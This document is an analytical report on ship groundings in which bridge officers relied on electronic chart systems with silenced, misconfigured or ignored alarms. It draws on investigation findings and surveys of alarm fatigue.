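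They would have had to do so for every passage. At high water that evening the tide was due to reach 9.9 m, and the same formula then gives a safety depth of 5.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 − 9.9 = −2.7 m, so the ferry could have passed over rocks that stand 2.7 m above chart datum. The correct figure changed by 9 m in under six hours, so any fixed setting would have been dangerous at some times or far too cautious at others.

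Entering the correct figure would not have solved the problem. The chart had no 6.3 m contour, so the ECDIS would have used the next deeper one, at 10 m, which would have made the Little Russel look impassable. The officers took the ship through it routinely, so they would presumably have learned to disregard the display.

The guard zone, which Transas calls the "safety frame", was off. The company's manual warned that without it an alarm would usually come too late. But the zone's narrowest setting reached 0.1 nautical miles (185 m) to each side, and beside the Roustel there was only about 46 m of safe water to port of the track. The zone would have touched the shoal and raised an alarm even if the ship had been exactly on track. MAIB concluded that the guard zone could not distinguish safety from danger at this point. The echo sounder was running, but its alarm depth was set to 0 m, which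 disabled the alarm. The rocks were so steep that a sensible setting would probably have given no useful warning either.

The officers could have shown the real limits by drawing a danger line by hand around all the water shallower than 6.3 m, similar to the line OCIMF recommends where a chart lacks the right contour. They had learned the method in training but did not use it on board. MAIB thought it would have given the most accurate electronic picture of the safe water, and reconstructed the display to show this.

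The line is correct for only one height of tide, which is a serious weakness. Halfway between low and high water that day, the level would have been rising by roughly 2.4 m an hour. A half-hour change to the ship's schedule, like the one the master made that morning, could then leave the line wrong by more than a metre. An officer who trusted an old line might be worse off than one who had no line and looked at the soundings. The 6.3 m line in the reconstruction also left out the allowance for survey error in depth. The chart's grade implied a possible error of 50 m in position as well, about the full width of the safe water to port, so no line drawn on that chart could have made it safe to use the whole gap.

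The cross-track distance (XTD) setting fitted the channel best. Its limit to port was 0.025 nautical miles, or 50 yards, almost exactly the width of the safe water. The ship would have missed the shoal if it had stayed within that limit. The alarm was active on the screen from 1504 until the grounding, and nobody responded.

The cross-track distance (XTD) setting was right, but the officers probably did not know that it marked the edge of safe water. The company's route did not specify an XTD, and the crew had not worked one out for the day's tide. They often departed from the approved route, so they were probably also used to seeing the cross-track alarm.

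Which side of the track the ship was on when the alarm began is unclear. MAIB places the ship to starboard of the transit at 1500 and has it crossing to port at 1512, but also describes it as east of the approved track, which is the port side, throughout the approach. If the ship was to starboard when the alarm began, the same message covered a harmless deviation and then a dangerous one. An officer who had dismissed the alarm at 1504 would have seen no new message at 1513.

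The company later took a simpler approach to the depth problem, barring its conventional ferries from the Little Russel when the height of tide was below 4.0 m. At 4.0 m of tide, the calculation including survey error becomes 5.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 + 1.2 − 4.0 = 4.4 m, so the old 5 m contour, which was dangerous on 14 July, would be deep enough. The tide limit thus made a fixed setting workable, although there is no evidence in the investigation that the company chose the figure for this reason.

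### Silence as company policy

The ECDIS on the Commodore Clipper made no sound because its audible alarm had been disabled, whereas nobody established why the Ovit's was silent. After the ECDIS became the primary means of navigation, its alarms went off so often that bridge teams across the fleet complained of the distraction. The masters raised this with the company, which allowed them to disable the audible alarms on all its ships, though the visual alarms remained. The company did not tell the Bahamas, where the ferry was registered, although silencing the alarm breached IMO's standard.

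The company believed that silencing the ECDIS alarm would make its ships safer, and MAIB had some sympathy with the argument. Silencing it could help in pilotage waters, with several alert officers on the bridge. But the company had silenced it permanently. For most of the Channel crossing, before the chief officer and master came up for the arrival, one officer had charge of the watch, and an alarm might have been that officer's only warning of a mistake.

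It is hard to say whether an audible alarm would have prevented the grounding. With sound enabled, the XTD alarm would have started at 1504, 11 minutes before the impact, but the master already knew that the ship was off the line and was steering back towards it. He needed to know that being 100 yards off was dangerous, and he would not have learned that from an alarm unless someone had already explained what the limit meant. Even so, MAIB listed the disabled sound as a direct contributor.

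MAIB's summary page, *Grounding and flooding of ro-ro ferry Commodore Clipper* (2015), lists the disabled alarm with the unsuitable settings and ignored warnings as evidence that the ECDIS "was not being utilised effectively". It does not mention that the company had approved disabling the alarm, so a reader could easily mistake this for another lapse by the officers.

After the accident, investigators recommended that the company improve its use of ECDIS safety features, including "observation of all alarms". The company accepted this only in part and kept the sound off. MAIB's annual report for 2015 gives the company's reasons. The ship had a single ECDIS, and changing the audible alarm meant taking it out of navigational mode. The crew would have had to do this after leaving pilotage waters and again before re-entering them, losing their main navigation display each time. The company considered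 this undesirable, so the sound had to stay either on or off for the entire passage. Because its routes ran close to the coast, the company chose to leave it off, at least until manufacturers reduced the number of alarms.

The company's argument is better than it first appears. It objected to interrupting navigation to enable an alarm, more than to having one in open water, and a simple mute button that switched itself off outside port would have solved the problem. Still, its choice left the lone officer in mid-Channel without a safeguard for the convenience of the larger team near the harbour. MAIB replied that "large sections of the industry appear to have little faith" in ECDIS alarms, and left the recommendation open.

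### Seven inspections

Between March 2013 and the grounding, the ship had seven audits and inspections, and none reported a navigational fault. Two were internal company audits, one was an audit by the classification society DNV, one was a flag state inspection, and three were port state control inspections, which governments carry out on foreign ships in their ports. In May 2014, the company's auditor recorded a "very high level of knowledge of vessel procedures". DNV's surveyor reviewed navigation and voyage planning on 3 June, six weeks before the accident, and found them satisfactory.

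Only four of the seven inspections took place after the ECDIS became the primary means of navigation, so the total of seven slightly overstates the failure to find the silent alarm. The company's own auditors also had less reason to report something the company allowed, but that did not apply to external inspectors. As with the Ovit, MAIB suspected that many inspectors had limited experience with ECDIS.

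The inspectors also missed the habit of cutting inside the approved route, which a visit in port would be unlikely to reveal. The company was better placed to find it, because its marine manager sailed with each ship once a year to assess the bridge team and downloaded navigation data at random for analysis ashore. It isn't clear whether any of those downloads covered the Little Russel, but the AIS data that investigators used afterwards clearly showed the pattern.

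### "A string of fishing pots"

The impact was loud and violent enough to alarm many of the crew. The master told the two officers to look astern. He then cut the power to 70% and turned to port. The officers saw nothing unusual. No alarm had sounded, and the steering and engines were responding normally, so the master returned to full sea speed.

The master then telephoned the chief engineer, who had served on the ship since 1999 and said he had never felt a shudder like it. The master assured him that the water had been deep enough and said the propellers must have picked something up, perhaps a string of fishing pots. The chief engineer accepted this and took no further immediate action. The master told the chief officer that the ship could safely have passed even closer to the beacon.

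MAIB called this denial and thought the absence of alarms had reinforced it. But the lack of alarms was evidence of safety only if they would have sounded in an emergency, and almost none on this ship could. The company had silenced the ECDIS, and the crew had the guard zone switched off and the echo sounder alarm set to zero. The rocks had opened two empty spaces in the double bottom that had no flooding alarms. They had also holed ballast tanks that were already full, so the ship's stability barely changed. The steering and propulsion worked normally because the rocks happened to miss the rudders and propellers, so they were real but weak evidence that the ship was safe.

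The depth calculation probably did more than the silence to mislead the master. Because of it, he believed the ship could not touch the bottom there, so when it did, he looked for another cause. The Ovit's chief officer had likewise put his grounding down to engine trouble, but he did not know there was a bank beneath him. The Commodore Clipper's master knew which shoal he had crossed, but he ruled out a grounding because of a calculation that was wrong by more than a metre.

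He took a similar risk again within minutes, for the same reason. The ferry passed less than 100 yards from Grune au Rouge and then over the edge of another shoal, Boue de la Rade, which the chart also showed at 5.2 m. The ferry entered the harbour at 1527. The crew did not check for damage or tell the coastguard, although the company's grounding checklist required both. They had regularly practised for fires and for abandoning ship, but not for a grounding.

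Divers found the damage during the hull inspection that the master had hurried to accommodate. By the time they reported it, at about 1700, the crew had finished the lifeboat drill and were loading passengers and vehicles for the next voyage. A deep gouge ran along about two-thirds of the hull. The double bottom had contained the flooding, and without the inspection the ferry might well have gone back to sea with the damage undiscovered. The harbourmaster heard about the accident at 1730, more than two hours after the impact, and the authorities immediately suspended the master's pilotage licence.

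The company expected repairs to keep the ship out of service until late August. MDS Transmodal's *Review of Commodore Clipper incident and operator response* (2014), written for Jersey's harbourmaster, reprints BBC reports in which the company at first described a "technical incident". The next day the company's chief executive, James Fulford, called the strike "a mystery" and mentioned a suggestion that a recent earthquake had changed the seabed. But the survey in March had already found the rock at 4.6 m, and even the charted 5.2 m would have been too shallow at the ferry's speed.

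## Do other groundings show the same pattern?

Most of the other groundings show the same pattern. The table compares the groundings of the Ovit and the Commodore Clipper with seven others, from 2008 to 2021, in which officers were navigating by electronic chart. On seven of the nine ships the audible alarm was off or not working. On an eighth, the CFL Performer, the officers had not set up a guard zone, so the contour alarm could not go off.

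| Ship and year | Settings | Alarms | Who checked the route | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT Cortesia, 2008 | Safety contour 30 m for a draught of 11.75 m | Chart alarms probably off, no sound | Route was safe, but the ship had left it | Poor skills with the system |
| CFL Performer, 2008 | Safety contour reportedly 30 m, no guard zone | Contour alarm inactive | Chief officer, by eye | None for the officers on board |
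| CSL Thames, 2011 | Safety contour 10 m, unsuitable for the draught | Visual alarm unseen, sound disconnected | Ship had left its route to avoid another vessel | Insufficient knowledge |
| Ovit, 2013 | Safety contour 30 m, XTD zero | Contour alarm absent, no sound | Third officer, by eye | General and model-specific |
| Commodore Clipper, 2014 | Safety contour 5 m, guard zone off | XTD alarm ignored, sound disabled | Company-approved route, not checked against the day's tide | General and model-specific |
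| Muros, 2016 | Safety contour suitable, safety depth too shallow, guard zone off | Contour alarm inactive, sound disabled | Second officer, by eye | General and model-specific |
| Kea Trader, 2017 | Unknown to the watchkeepers | On-screen cautions overlooked, sound muted | No independent check | Familiarisation forms completed |
| Kaami, 2020 | Safety contour 5 m for a draught of 5.4 m, guard zone off | Contour alarm inactive, no sound | Master alone | General and model-specific |
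| BBC Marmara, 2021 | XTD overlapped an island, guard zone two minutes | Both alarms sounded | Approved route, but a different version was in use | General and model-specific |

Five of these ships (the CFL Performer, Ovit, Muros, Kea Trader and Kaami) followed a planned track over a charted danger, and nobody had independently checked the final route on any of them. The other four were off their planned track when they ran aground.

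### The Muros: a new route at midnight

The Muros is the most instructive of the later cases because its second officer knew how to use the ECDIS. At 0248 on 3 December 2016, the ship ran onto Haisborough Sand, a long shoal off the Norfolk coast, while following a track she had drawn less than three hours earlier. She had trained on the ship's ECDIS model, a Maris 900 like the Ovit's, and investigators who later watched her work through its menus thought she did it well.

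The ship was carrying fertiliser from Teesport, in north-east England, to Rochefort in France. The master usually signed the second officer's plans as soon as it was convenient, and he signed this one after sailing. When he looked at it again that evening, he saw that it went by the North Hinder junction. He preferred the shorter, more familiar route through the Sunk traffic separation scheme. When the second officer came to relieve him just before midnight, he told her to change the plan, and he left the bridge about 20 minutes later.

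She therefore had to replan the voyage while keeping the watch. MAIB pointed out that the master could have stayed until she finished, or she could have called him back to check the result. Apparently neither of them considered it.

She dragged four waypoints westwards and scrolled along the new route from south to north. Near Cross Sand, a shoal south of Haisborough Sand, the coarse chart seemed to show the track passing close to the safety contour. She zoomed in, and the more detailed chart showed that the ship would clear it by more than a mile. After she zoomed out again, the gap at Haisborough Sand looked about the same, so she assumed that the real clearance was the same too and did not zoom in to check.

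When she saved the route, the ECDIS automatically checked it and opened a window listing more than 3,000 warnings, including one for grounding on Haisborough Sand. She closed the window without reading the list. The check covered the whole voyage from berth to berth, and she assumed the warnings came mainly from the pilotage at either end, where a ship has to pass close to shallow water, which was a reasonable guess about most of them. She knew how to check a single leg, which would have produced a much shorter list, but she seldom used the function because so many of its warnings were trivial.

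The Muros's display was better set up than the Ovit's. The safety contour was set to 8.5 m, which was sensible for a draught of 6.2 m, and the ECDIS used the chart's 10 m line. The night display showed safe water in black and unsafe water in blue, and the master's rule was to keep out of the blue except in pilotage waters. The Muros crossed into the blue at about 0218 and stayed there for half an hour. Two minutes after the ship crossed, the second officer noticed that its speed had dropped to 9.1 knots. She thought this odd, because the wind and sea had not changed, but she did not act on it.

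She may not have been awake the whole time. She was sitting in a comfortable chair on a dark, quiet bridge, and MAIB thought that she was at best barely alert and might have dozed off for short periods. A working alarm would have been most useful in exactly this situation. The guard zone's setting was ten minutes ahead, so the contour alarm was due at about 0208, 40 minutes before the grounding. Three separate things prevented it:

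- The guard zone was switched off.
- The safety depth, at 7 m, was shallower than the safety contour, the same combination as on the Ovit.
- Someone had disabled the sound through software that normally only service engineers use.

MAIB's explanation of the silence mentions only the guard zone and the sound. But its simulations imply that the safety depth also mattered, because an officer who switched the guard zone back on would still have had no contour alarm.

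The officers could not have switched it on, because the guard zone and depth settings were locked with a password they reportedly did not know. The lock also kept them from adapting the safety contour to a different draught. MAIB could not find out who had locked the settings or when, but the crew considered the absence of alarms an advantage. An internal audit in January 2016 and an external one by the Spanish maritime authority in March had found no fault with the ship's navigation procedures.

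The master tried to refloat the ship at the next high water but failed. Salvors refloated it on 9 December, and it had to be towed to Rotterdam because its rudder was damaged.

### Other tracks over charted dangers

The Dutch cargo ship CFL Performer had grounded on the same bank eight years earlier, in daylight. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of CFL Performer* (2008), the master wanted to reach the Humber an hour sooner to catch high water. The evening before the grounding, he and the chief officer planned a quicker route in about five minutes. The chief officer checked each leg by eye and noticed that the ship would leave a green buoy to port near Haisborough Sand. This might have made him look again, but he did not investigate.

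The ECDIS displayed the new plan's name in red, as it did for any unchecked plan. The name of the original plan from Suriname had also been red, so the officers had probably grown used to the colour. The second officer spent much of his watch preparing paperwork for an audit. When the master felt a change in the ship's vibration and told him to check the depth, the second officer looked at the ECDIS instead of switching on the echo sounder, and reported there was nothing to worry about. The ship came free after 15 minutes without damage.

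None of the officers on the CFL Performer had ECDIS training, and they did not know what the safety contour meant or how to set a guard zone. The company had trained the first crew in November 2007, before the ship entered service, but made no arrangements for officers who joined later. MAIB called the need for mandatory training "compelling". The Muros's officers had the training that MAIB had wanted, and their ship still grounded on the same bank after a similar last-minute change. Lack of training therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although training may still have prevented other groundings, because a ship that avoids a bank never appears in an investigation.

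MAIB's 2008 report also listed earlier accidents with electronic charts. On one ferry, in 2004, the crew had not enabled the guard zone correctly. On another, in 2006, a safety contour of 30 m had turned the display blue, so the bridge team could hardly see that they were leaving the channel. MAIB published this report five years before the Ovit grounded with the same 30 m contour.

The container ship Kea Trader grounded off New Caledonia in July 2017. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Navigation Safety* (2021) summarises the findings of Transport Malta's investigation. A minor change to the voyage plan had put the track over an isolated danger. The crew zoomed in, possibly beyond the proper scale of the chart, and the danger symbol then appeared to lie outside the track. Such a symbol stays about the same size on the screen as the officer zooms in, so it covers less of the surrounding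 sea. The Muros's second officer had made the opposite mistake, by not zooming in far enough. The route check would have been useful, but nobody had enabled it, and the master had not signed the plan. Officers on several watches overlooked repeated "caution area" messages. The hull later broke in heavy seas during the salvage attempt, and the ship was a total loss.

The Kaami, a cargo ship bound from Ireland to Sweden with waste-derived fuel, hit the Sgeir Graidach shoal off the west coast of Scotland on 23 March 2020. It was also a total loss. MAIB's *Grounding of the general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021) reports that the master planned the voyage alone, in under two hours, because the chief officer was busy with cargo. The company's procedures called for the chief officer to plan and the master to approve, but did not cover voyages planned by the master. The chief officer did not think it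 his place to check a master's work.

The safety contour was set to 5.0 m, less than the ship's draught of 5.4 m, and nobody had changed it since the crew joined a month earlier. The track crossed even the 5.0 m contour. If the guard zone had been on, the contour alarm would have appeared three minutes before the ship reached the contour. At 10.6 knots, that is about half a nautical mile, probably enough for a 90 m ship to turn away if the officer reacted at once. However, the alarm would have been silent because all the buzzers were also at zero volume.

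After the accident, MAIB ran the route check. For the whole voyage, the check listed 479 errors, including a second place, off Denmark, where the ship would probably have run aground. For the leg that crossed Sgeir Graidach, it listed only 15, including the crossing of the safety contour. An officer could read 15 items in a minute or two. MAIB states that the master did not run the check, although the ECDIS held no record of whether it had been run.

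The Kaami received one outside check six minutes before the grounding, when a watchkeeper on the fishing boat Ocean Harvest radioed that the ship was heading into "shoal waters". The chief officer thanked him and said he would be altering course in the next few minutes. He then made the 10° turn already in the voyage plan, and the ship struck the shoal. He seems to have thought the plan had already dealt with the danger.

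The company's auditor had checked the ship's voyage planning and use of ECDIS in February and found nothing wrong. He was a former master, but he had never sailed with ECDIS as the main means of navigation and had no training in it. The officers had certificates for both kinds of ECDIS training, but MAIB's summary page, *Grounding of general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021), concludes that the training had not given them the skills to use the system safely. The master, for instance, thought the display showed too much information but was not confident enough to change it.

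### Ships that had left a safe route

On 2 January 2008, more than five years before the Ovit, the container ship LT Cortesia also ran onto the Varne Bank, although its planned track passed safely to the south. Germany's Federal Bureau of Maritime Casualty Investigation (BSU) reconstructed the accident with MAIB in its report *Grounding of the LT CORTESIA on 2 January 2008* (2009). The chief officer turned to starboard at 0436 because he thought another ship would come too close. The BSU doubted that he needed to turn at all. His new course led between two buoys that mark the bank, and he apparently took them for fishing boats. The ship grounded 18 minutes later.

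The LT Cortesia's safety contour was set to 30 m, probably the default, so the display showed almost the whole traffic lane as unsafe. The chief officer was also using the night display, on which the bank and its buoy symbols nearly disappeared. When the BSU replayed the passage with a 20 m contour and daytime colours, the safe channel between the banks was easy to see, much as in MAIB's simulation of the Ovit's passage. The BSU thought the chart alarms were probably off, because none appeared on the recorded display. The radar marked both buoys as dangerous targets ten minutes before the grounding, but the officers had silenced its buzzer.

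The Nautical Institute's *LT Cortesia* (2009), a summary by a professional body for mariners, explains that the ship's electronic chart system did not meet the legal definition of ECDIS because it had no official charts installed. The BSU tested whether this mattered and found that the unofficial charts contained the same important depth information around the Varne Bank and that official ones would have given no better warning.

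The BBC Marmara grounding does not fit the pattern, because the ship's alarms worked. The cargo ship hit the island of Eilean Trodday at 0332 on 25 July 2021, a few miles from where the Kaami had grounded. MAIB's *Grounding of the general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023) reports that the second officer had been drinking beer and spirits with shipmates before his watch, at an informal wake for a crew member's relative. He drank more beer on the bridge, from cans the master had supplied, and was alone by 0058.

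At 0210 the ship missed a turn. The cross-track distance alarm began at 0214 and sounded 15 times before the second officer altered course. The new heading led back towards the planned track and then across it, towards the island. From 0248 the voyage data recorder picked up loud snoring. The contour alarm sounded at 0330, two minutes before the impact, and did not wake him.

So one alarm worked as intended and the other came too late for a man in that condition. Alcohol and sleep explain this accident better than any misunderstanding of ECDIS, but the settings still mattered. The guard zone extended only two minutes ahead, about 700 m at 11.2 knots. The XTD was 1,000 m on both sides of the track, which on the starboard side reached across the island, so the ship could hit land without triggering the XTD alarm.

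The company had bought a route from a planning service with a limit of 710 m on that side. The second officer had accepted it without changes, but the ECDIS held a different version. MAIB thought someone had loaded the wrong file. With the right file, the XTD alarm would have sounded before the ship reached the island, and MAIB suggested that it might have woken him, as it had after the missed turn.

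Two other safeguards, the watch alarm and a lookout, should have worked whatever the settings were. The crew habitually left the alarm off because they found resetting it a nuisance. The logbook recorded a lookout on the bridge when there was none. MAIB found that the crew routinely falsified such records to satisfy inspectors.

Sound was missing in the other cases, but an audible warning is not always enough to prevent a grounding. On the Kaami, someone warned the officer by radio and the officer answered promptly, but the ship still grounded. Spoken warnings also failed on the Priscilla, a cargo ship that grounded in the Pentland Firth in 2018 after drifting south of its track while the officer of the watch was distracted and possibly asleep. MAIB records that two shore stations warned him of danger ahead and that he did too little to avoid it. A warning works only if the officer can believe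 it and see what to do, and an officer with a poor picture of the surrounding water may not do either in time.

### Groundings that did not need an ECDIS

Ships also ran onto the same banks through errors that did not depend on an ECDIS. The bulk carrier Lowlands Maine grounded on the Varne Bank on 26 April 2006. Its chief officer had altered course towards the bank to get back to the planned track. The third officer then took over the watch, plotted the position and saw that the ship was back on track, but did not return it to the original heading. It is unclear what kind of chart the ship was using, but this mistake is just as easy to make with a paper chart.

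In a similar case, the cargo ship Douwent grounded on Haisborough Sand in February 2013, after the CFL Performer and before the Muros. According to MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Douwent* (2014), the waypoint selected in the satellite receiver was out of sequence with the plan. A month later another cargo ship, the Danio, grounded off north-east England because its chief officer had fallen asleep. He and the master were the only watchkeepers, working six hours on and six hours off.

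Tiredness is the strongest alternative to ECDIS as an explanation for these groundings as a whole. MAIB found in a 2004 study, when electronic charts were still uncommon, that a significant percentage of groundings happened between midnight and 0600. Six of the nine groundings in the table happened in that quarter of the day, by local time: the LT Cortesia, Ovit, Muros, Kea Trader, Kaami and BBC Marmara. The Kaami's chief officer was on watch for 12 hours in every 24 at sea and supervised the cargo in port.

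But tiredness does not account for everything. The Muros's second officer made her planning error at the start of her watch, after having eight hours to rest. The CFL Performer and the Commodore Clipper grounded in the afternoon. Tiredness is probably a better explanation for why officers failed to notice the danger than for why the planned route led into it.

### What can a list of accidents prove?

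These investigations are good evidence of how a grounding happens. MAIB showed in a simulator that a certain combination of depth settings stops the contour alarm on the Maris 900. The combination may be rare, but it would stop the alarm on any ship with that version of the software. Investigators also found the weaknesses repeatedly, across more than one crew, company and manufacturer.

The groundings are poor evidence of how much any of these weaknesses raises the risk, because investigators examine an ECDIS after a ship has run aground and almost never after one has arrived safely. Seven of the nine ships had no audible alarm, which would be striking if only one ship in five sailed that way, but roughly what one would expect by chance if four in five did. The reports don't show the true proportion, but it may be high. The Commodore Clipper's owner had allowed alarms to be silenced across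 its whole fleet, and MAIB wrote in 2017 that switching off automated functions was "potentially widespread".

The list leaves out ships that did not ground, such as the Emma Janneke, which belonged to the BBC Marmara's managers. In March 2022 its master fell asleep on watch in the Dover Strait, with no lookout and the watch alarm off. The ship left its traffic lane, crossed a bank called the South Falls and passed within about 550 m of a lightship. MAIB made a preliminary assessment because the coastguard had seen the ship leave the lane; in quieter waters, probably nobody ashore would have heard of the incident.

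The sample also comes largely from one source, since MAIB investigated eight of the nine groundings (one jointly with the BSU). Its reports cite one another, and by 2016 its inspectors presumably knew which ECDIS menus to check first. It is somewhat reassuring that Transport Malta found much the same on the Kea Trader.

Even a rise in ECDIS-related groundings would not show that ECDIS made ships less safe. MAIB reported such a rise in 2008, but use of the system was growing too. Suppose that ECDIS halves the risk, from 10 groundings a year per 1,000 ships to 5, and that a fleet of 1,000 ships goes from 10% ECDIS to 90%. (These figures are invented.)

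| | Groundings with ECDIS | Groundings with paper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ships with ECDIS, 900 with paper | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 900 ships with ECDIS, 100 with paper | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

Groundings of ships with ECDIS rise ninefold while the total number of groundings falls by about 40%. An investigator who looked only at those ships would conclude that the problem was getting worse.

Published casualty counts do not settle whether other groundings show the same pattern. AMSA recorded 11 groundings of regulated Australian vessels between 2016 and 2020 that were due to navigational issues. It identified 16 issues in them: seven of inadequate passage planning, five of poor navigational practices, three of poor watchkeeping, and one of unapproved ECDIS software. The planning failures could easily include misuse of an ECDIS, as on the Muros. The total also does not show whether ECDIS helped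 without the number of voyages, or a comparable count from the years of paper charts.

AMSA's inspection data have the advantage of including ships that have not grounded. Between 2018 and 2020, 23 of AMSA's 502 ship detentions (5%) were for ECDIS-related deficiencies, and all 23 involved officers who were unfamiliar with the system. This confirms that the weakness exists on ships that have not had an accident, but the 5% is a share of detentions, not of ships, so it does not show how common the weakness is. Inspectors had also missed the silent alarms on the Ovit and the Commodore Clipper.

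AMSA also cites the British and Danish study, which concluded that ECDIS contributes to safe navigation from the users' perspective. Users can judge whether the system makes their work easier and the ship's position clearer, but they are less able to judge its effect on accidents because most of them will never have one.

The SOLAS timetable would allow a better test, because existing tankers had to fit an ECDIS three years before some cargo ships. If ECDIS prevents groundings, groundings per ship per year should have fallen among tankers before they fell among those cargo ships. Groundings are rare, so the comparison would need many years of data from several countries. It would also need records of what each ship used, since many owners fitted ECDIS before the deadline. The small cargo ships that SOLAS exempts would not be a clean control group, because some of them also use ECDIS, as the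 Muros and the Kaami did.

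## Why do officers silence or ignore the alarms?

Officers silence or ignore ECDIS alarms mainly because the alarms sound often and seldom give information they need. Officers give this explanation themselves, and counts of bridge alarms support it. It explains their behaviour on a busy harbour approach better than on a quiet night watch, when most of the nine groundings happened.

### Ships that had not run aground

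Investigators from MAIB and its Danish counterpart, DMAIB, sailed on 31 ships of various types in European waters between February and July 2018 to see how officers use ECDIS on ships that arrive safely. They interviewed 155 ECDIS users, working from a list of questions but letting the officers raise other matters. Alarms were among the officers' most common complaints, and "fewer alarms" was among the changes they asked for most.

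The investigators concluded that their accident findings largely applied to the wider industry. In a joint statement, MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published* (2021), the heads of the two agencies wrote that frequent false alarms had reduced confidence in the warnings, and that "most operators disabled the alarms or ignored alerts".

That "most" is an impression from interviews and observation. A qualitative study of 31 ships in one region can show that a practice exists and how officers justify it, but not how common it is across the world fleet. The statement also combines disabling alarms with ignoring them, so it doesn't show what share of ships sail without audible alarms.

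DMAIB describes two coping strategies. Some officers disable or silence the alarms, while others leave them on but routinely acknowledge each one without investigating it. Either way, the alarm no longer helps anyone notice that something is wrong. Disabling alarms is probably worse, because an officer who has fallen asleep or lost track of the ship's position could still react to an audible alarm.

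The nearest thing to a percentage comes from the Shipowners' Club's *Investigating the effects of bridge alarms* (2019), a survey that a marine insurer ran in 2017 and 2018 with psychologists at Royal Holloway, University of London. Of the respondents, 45% agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them:

| Rank | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Masters | 44% |
| Chief officers | 41% |
| Second officers | 48% |
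| Third officers | 60% |

The club blamed repeated alarms that sounded for no apparent reason, and 89% of respondents called false alarms a problem. 57% also disagreed that an alarm's sound indicated its urgency. An officer who can't tell an urgent alarm from a trivial one by its sound has to walk over and read the screen, and may stop doing so after enough trivial ones.

These figures are rough. About 230 people answered, mostly masters, so the 60% for third officers may come from only a few replies. The club circulated the questionnaire through the trade press, where officers annoyed by alarms were probably more likely to fill it in. The questions also covered all the alarms on the bridge, not just those from the ECDIS. But the practice was common in every rank, so it is hard to blame on inexperienced juniors.

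Officers can dislike the alarms and still value ECDIS. Hasanspahić, Brčić and colleagues surveyed 154 active seafarers in 2021 and 2022 for *From Paper to Digital*, and 84% agreed that ECDIS had made navigation safer. The users in the British and Danish study valued it most for showing the ship's position continuously. An officer who mutes the alarms keeps that benefit, so muting seems to have no downside on an ordinary day.

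### Why not just fix the settings?

The investigators rarely saw officers adjust the ECDIS to give fewer and better alarms, although they thought this would be ideal.

The most common difficulty for the officers in the study who planned voyages was defining safe water with the safety contour, whatever model of ECDIS they used. The Commodore Clipper's crew had an extreme form of this problem. The planners in the study asked for more closely spaced depth lines and live tidal data, neither of which an officer can supply from the bridge.

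The study's summary, reprinted by the shipping news site MaritimeCyprus, distinguishes "official workarounds", which appear in recognised guidance, from unofficial ones, such as disabling the alarm. Some officers ignored the contour. The investigators saw the workarounds as attempts to cope with a bad display. An officer who disables the contour alarm may therefore be trying to get a usable chart, and losing the warning is a side effect.

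Better settings would not have removed every needless alarm anyway, because some isolated dangers set off an alarm whatever the officer enters.

Lack of knowledge also contributes. Many users were reluctant to change a setting during a voyage because they did not know what else it would affect. This caution was reasonable, given how the two depth settings interacted on the Maris 900. One third officer had looked up "guard zone" in the manual and found nothing, because the manufacturer called it "look-ahead". When an unfamiliar alarm appeared, officers on some ships called the second officer, who had planned the route.

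Many companies have responded by prescribing the settings. In the survey by Hasanspahić and colleagues, 93% of seafarers said their company had a procedure for the safety contour, but the methods of calculating it varied, and the researchers thought some were unsafe. DMAIB found that prescribed settings made practice more consistent and helped some users, but did not always suit the waters a ship was in. Prescribed settings can also discourage an officer from making a sensible change.

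### How often do bridge alarms sound?

No single log records every alarm on a ship's bridge, so researchers from the classification society Lloyd's Register counted them with pen and paper. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) reports counts from two sister passenger ships less than three years old. Each was making an overnight passage of about 160 nautical miles between Spanish islands in calm weather. One ship used the ECDIS and radar settings its company required, while the master of the other had ordered more relaxed settings.

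The ship with the company's settings had 352 bridge alarms in just under 16 hours, and its sister ship had 105 in about the same time. The table compares their hourly rates with an earlier count on three passenger ships.

| Average bridge alarms per hour | Open sea | Coastal waters | Confined waters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passenger ships, 2004 | 3.2 | 10.8 | 26.2 |
| Ship with company settings | 14.7 | 26.1 | 41.6 |
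| Sister ship with relaxed settings | 4.3 | 10.5 | 14.2 |

Schliemann-Haug averaged the alarm rates on the two newer ships and found almost three times as many alarms in the open sea as in 2004, but almost all of that increase comes from one ship. The sister ship's rates were close to the 2004 figures in open and coastal waters and much lower in confined waters.

The master's settings probably explain a good deal of the difference between the sister ships, since the ECDIS and radar together gave 176 alarms on the noisier ship and 28 on the other. But other things differed too. The noisier ship left through a long harbour entrance and met slightly more traffic. Its propulsion control panel also gave 59 alarms, against four from the propulsion and bow thruster controls on the other ship, and ECDIS and radar settings could hardly explain that gap.

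The researchers made a third count on the noisier ship during a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar. They recorded 163 alarms in 2 hours and 41 minutes, about one a minute, nearly all from the ECDIS and radar. The officers described the traffic as lighter than usual and, when asked, guessed that there had been between 50 and 70 alarms. They had been navigating mainly by looking out of the window while a quartermaster went round muting the alarms. Schliemann-Haug concluded that the officers had abandoned the alarm system with good reason.

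The low guess is a problem for surveys because officers who miss more than half the alarms around them can't reliably report how many they get, or perhaps how many they ignore.

Schliemann-Haug reprints a letter from the captain of one of the world's ten largest cruise ships, whose bridge was even noisier. In 14 days the captain counted 2,748 audible navigation alarms, or 196 a day. Each ECDIS alarm sounded on 12 displays, slightly out of time, at more than 85 decibels, when the normal level on the bridge was 55 to 60. During arrivals, an alarm for leaving the route corridor went off every 10 to 15 seconds, partly because the ship had to maintain that corridor right up to the pier. The noise sometimes kept the helmsman from hearing orders. The captain wrote that, in the past, putting tape over the buzzer had been about the only way to quieten it.

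This captain knew the system well, had raised the problem with the manufacturer, and had reduced the alarms as far as seemed safe. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain the setting on this ship, though it may explain bad settings on some others.

Officers seldom need to act on the alarms they do read. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025), a conference paper based on the same fieldwork, reports what officers said about the ten most typical alarms on their ship. Bridge officers said that 25.5% required action and that they read and quickly forgot 32%. A 1990s survey of control room operators at power and chemical plants found a similar share requiring action, 26%. This suggests that the problem has more to do with alarm systems than with seafarers.

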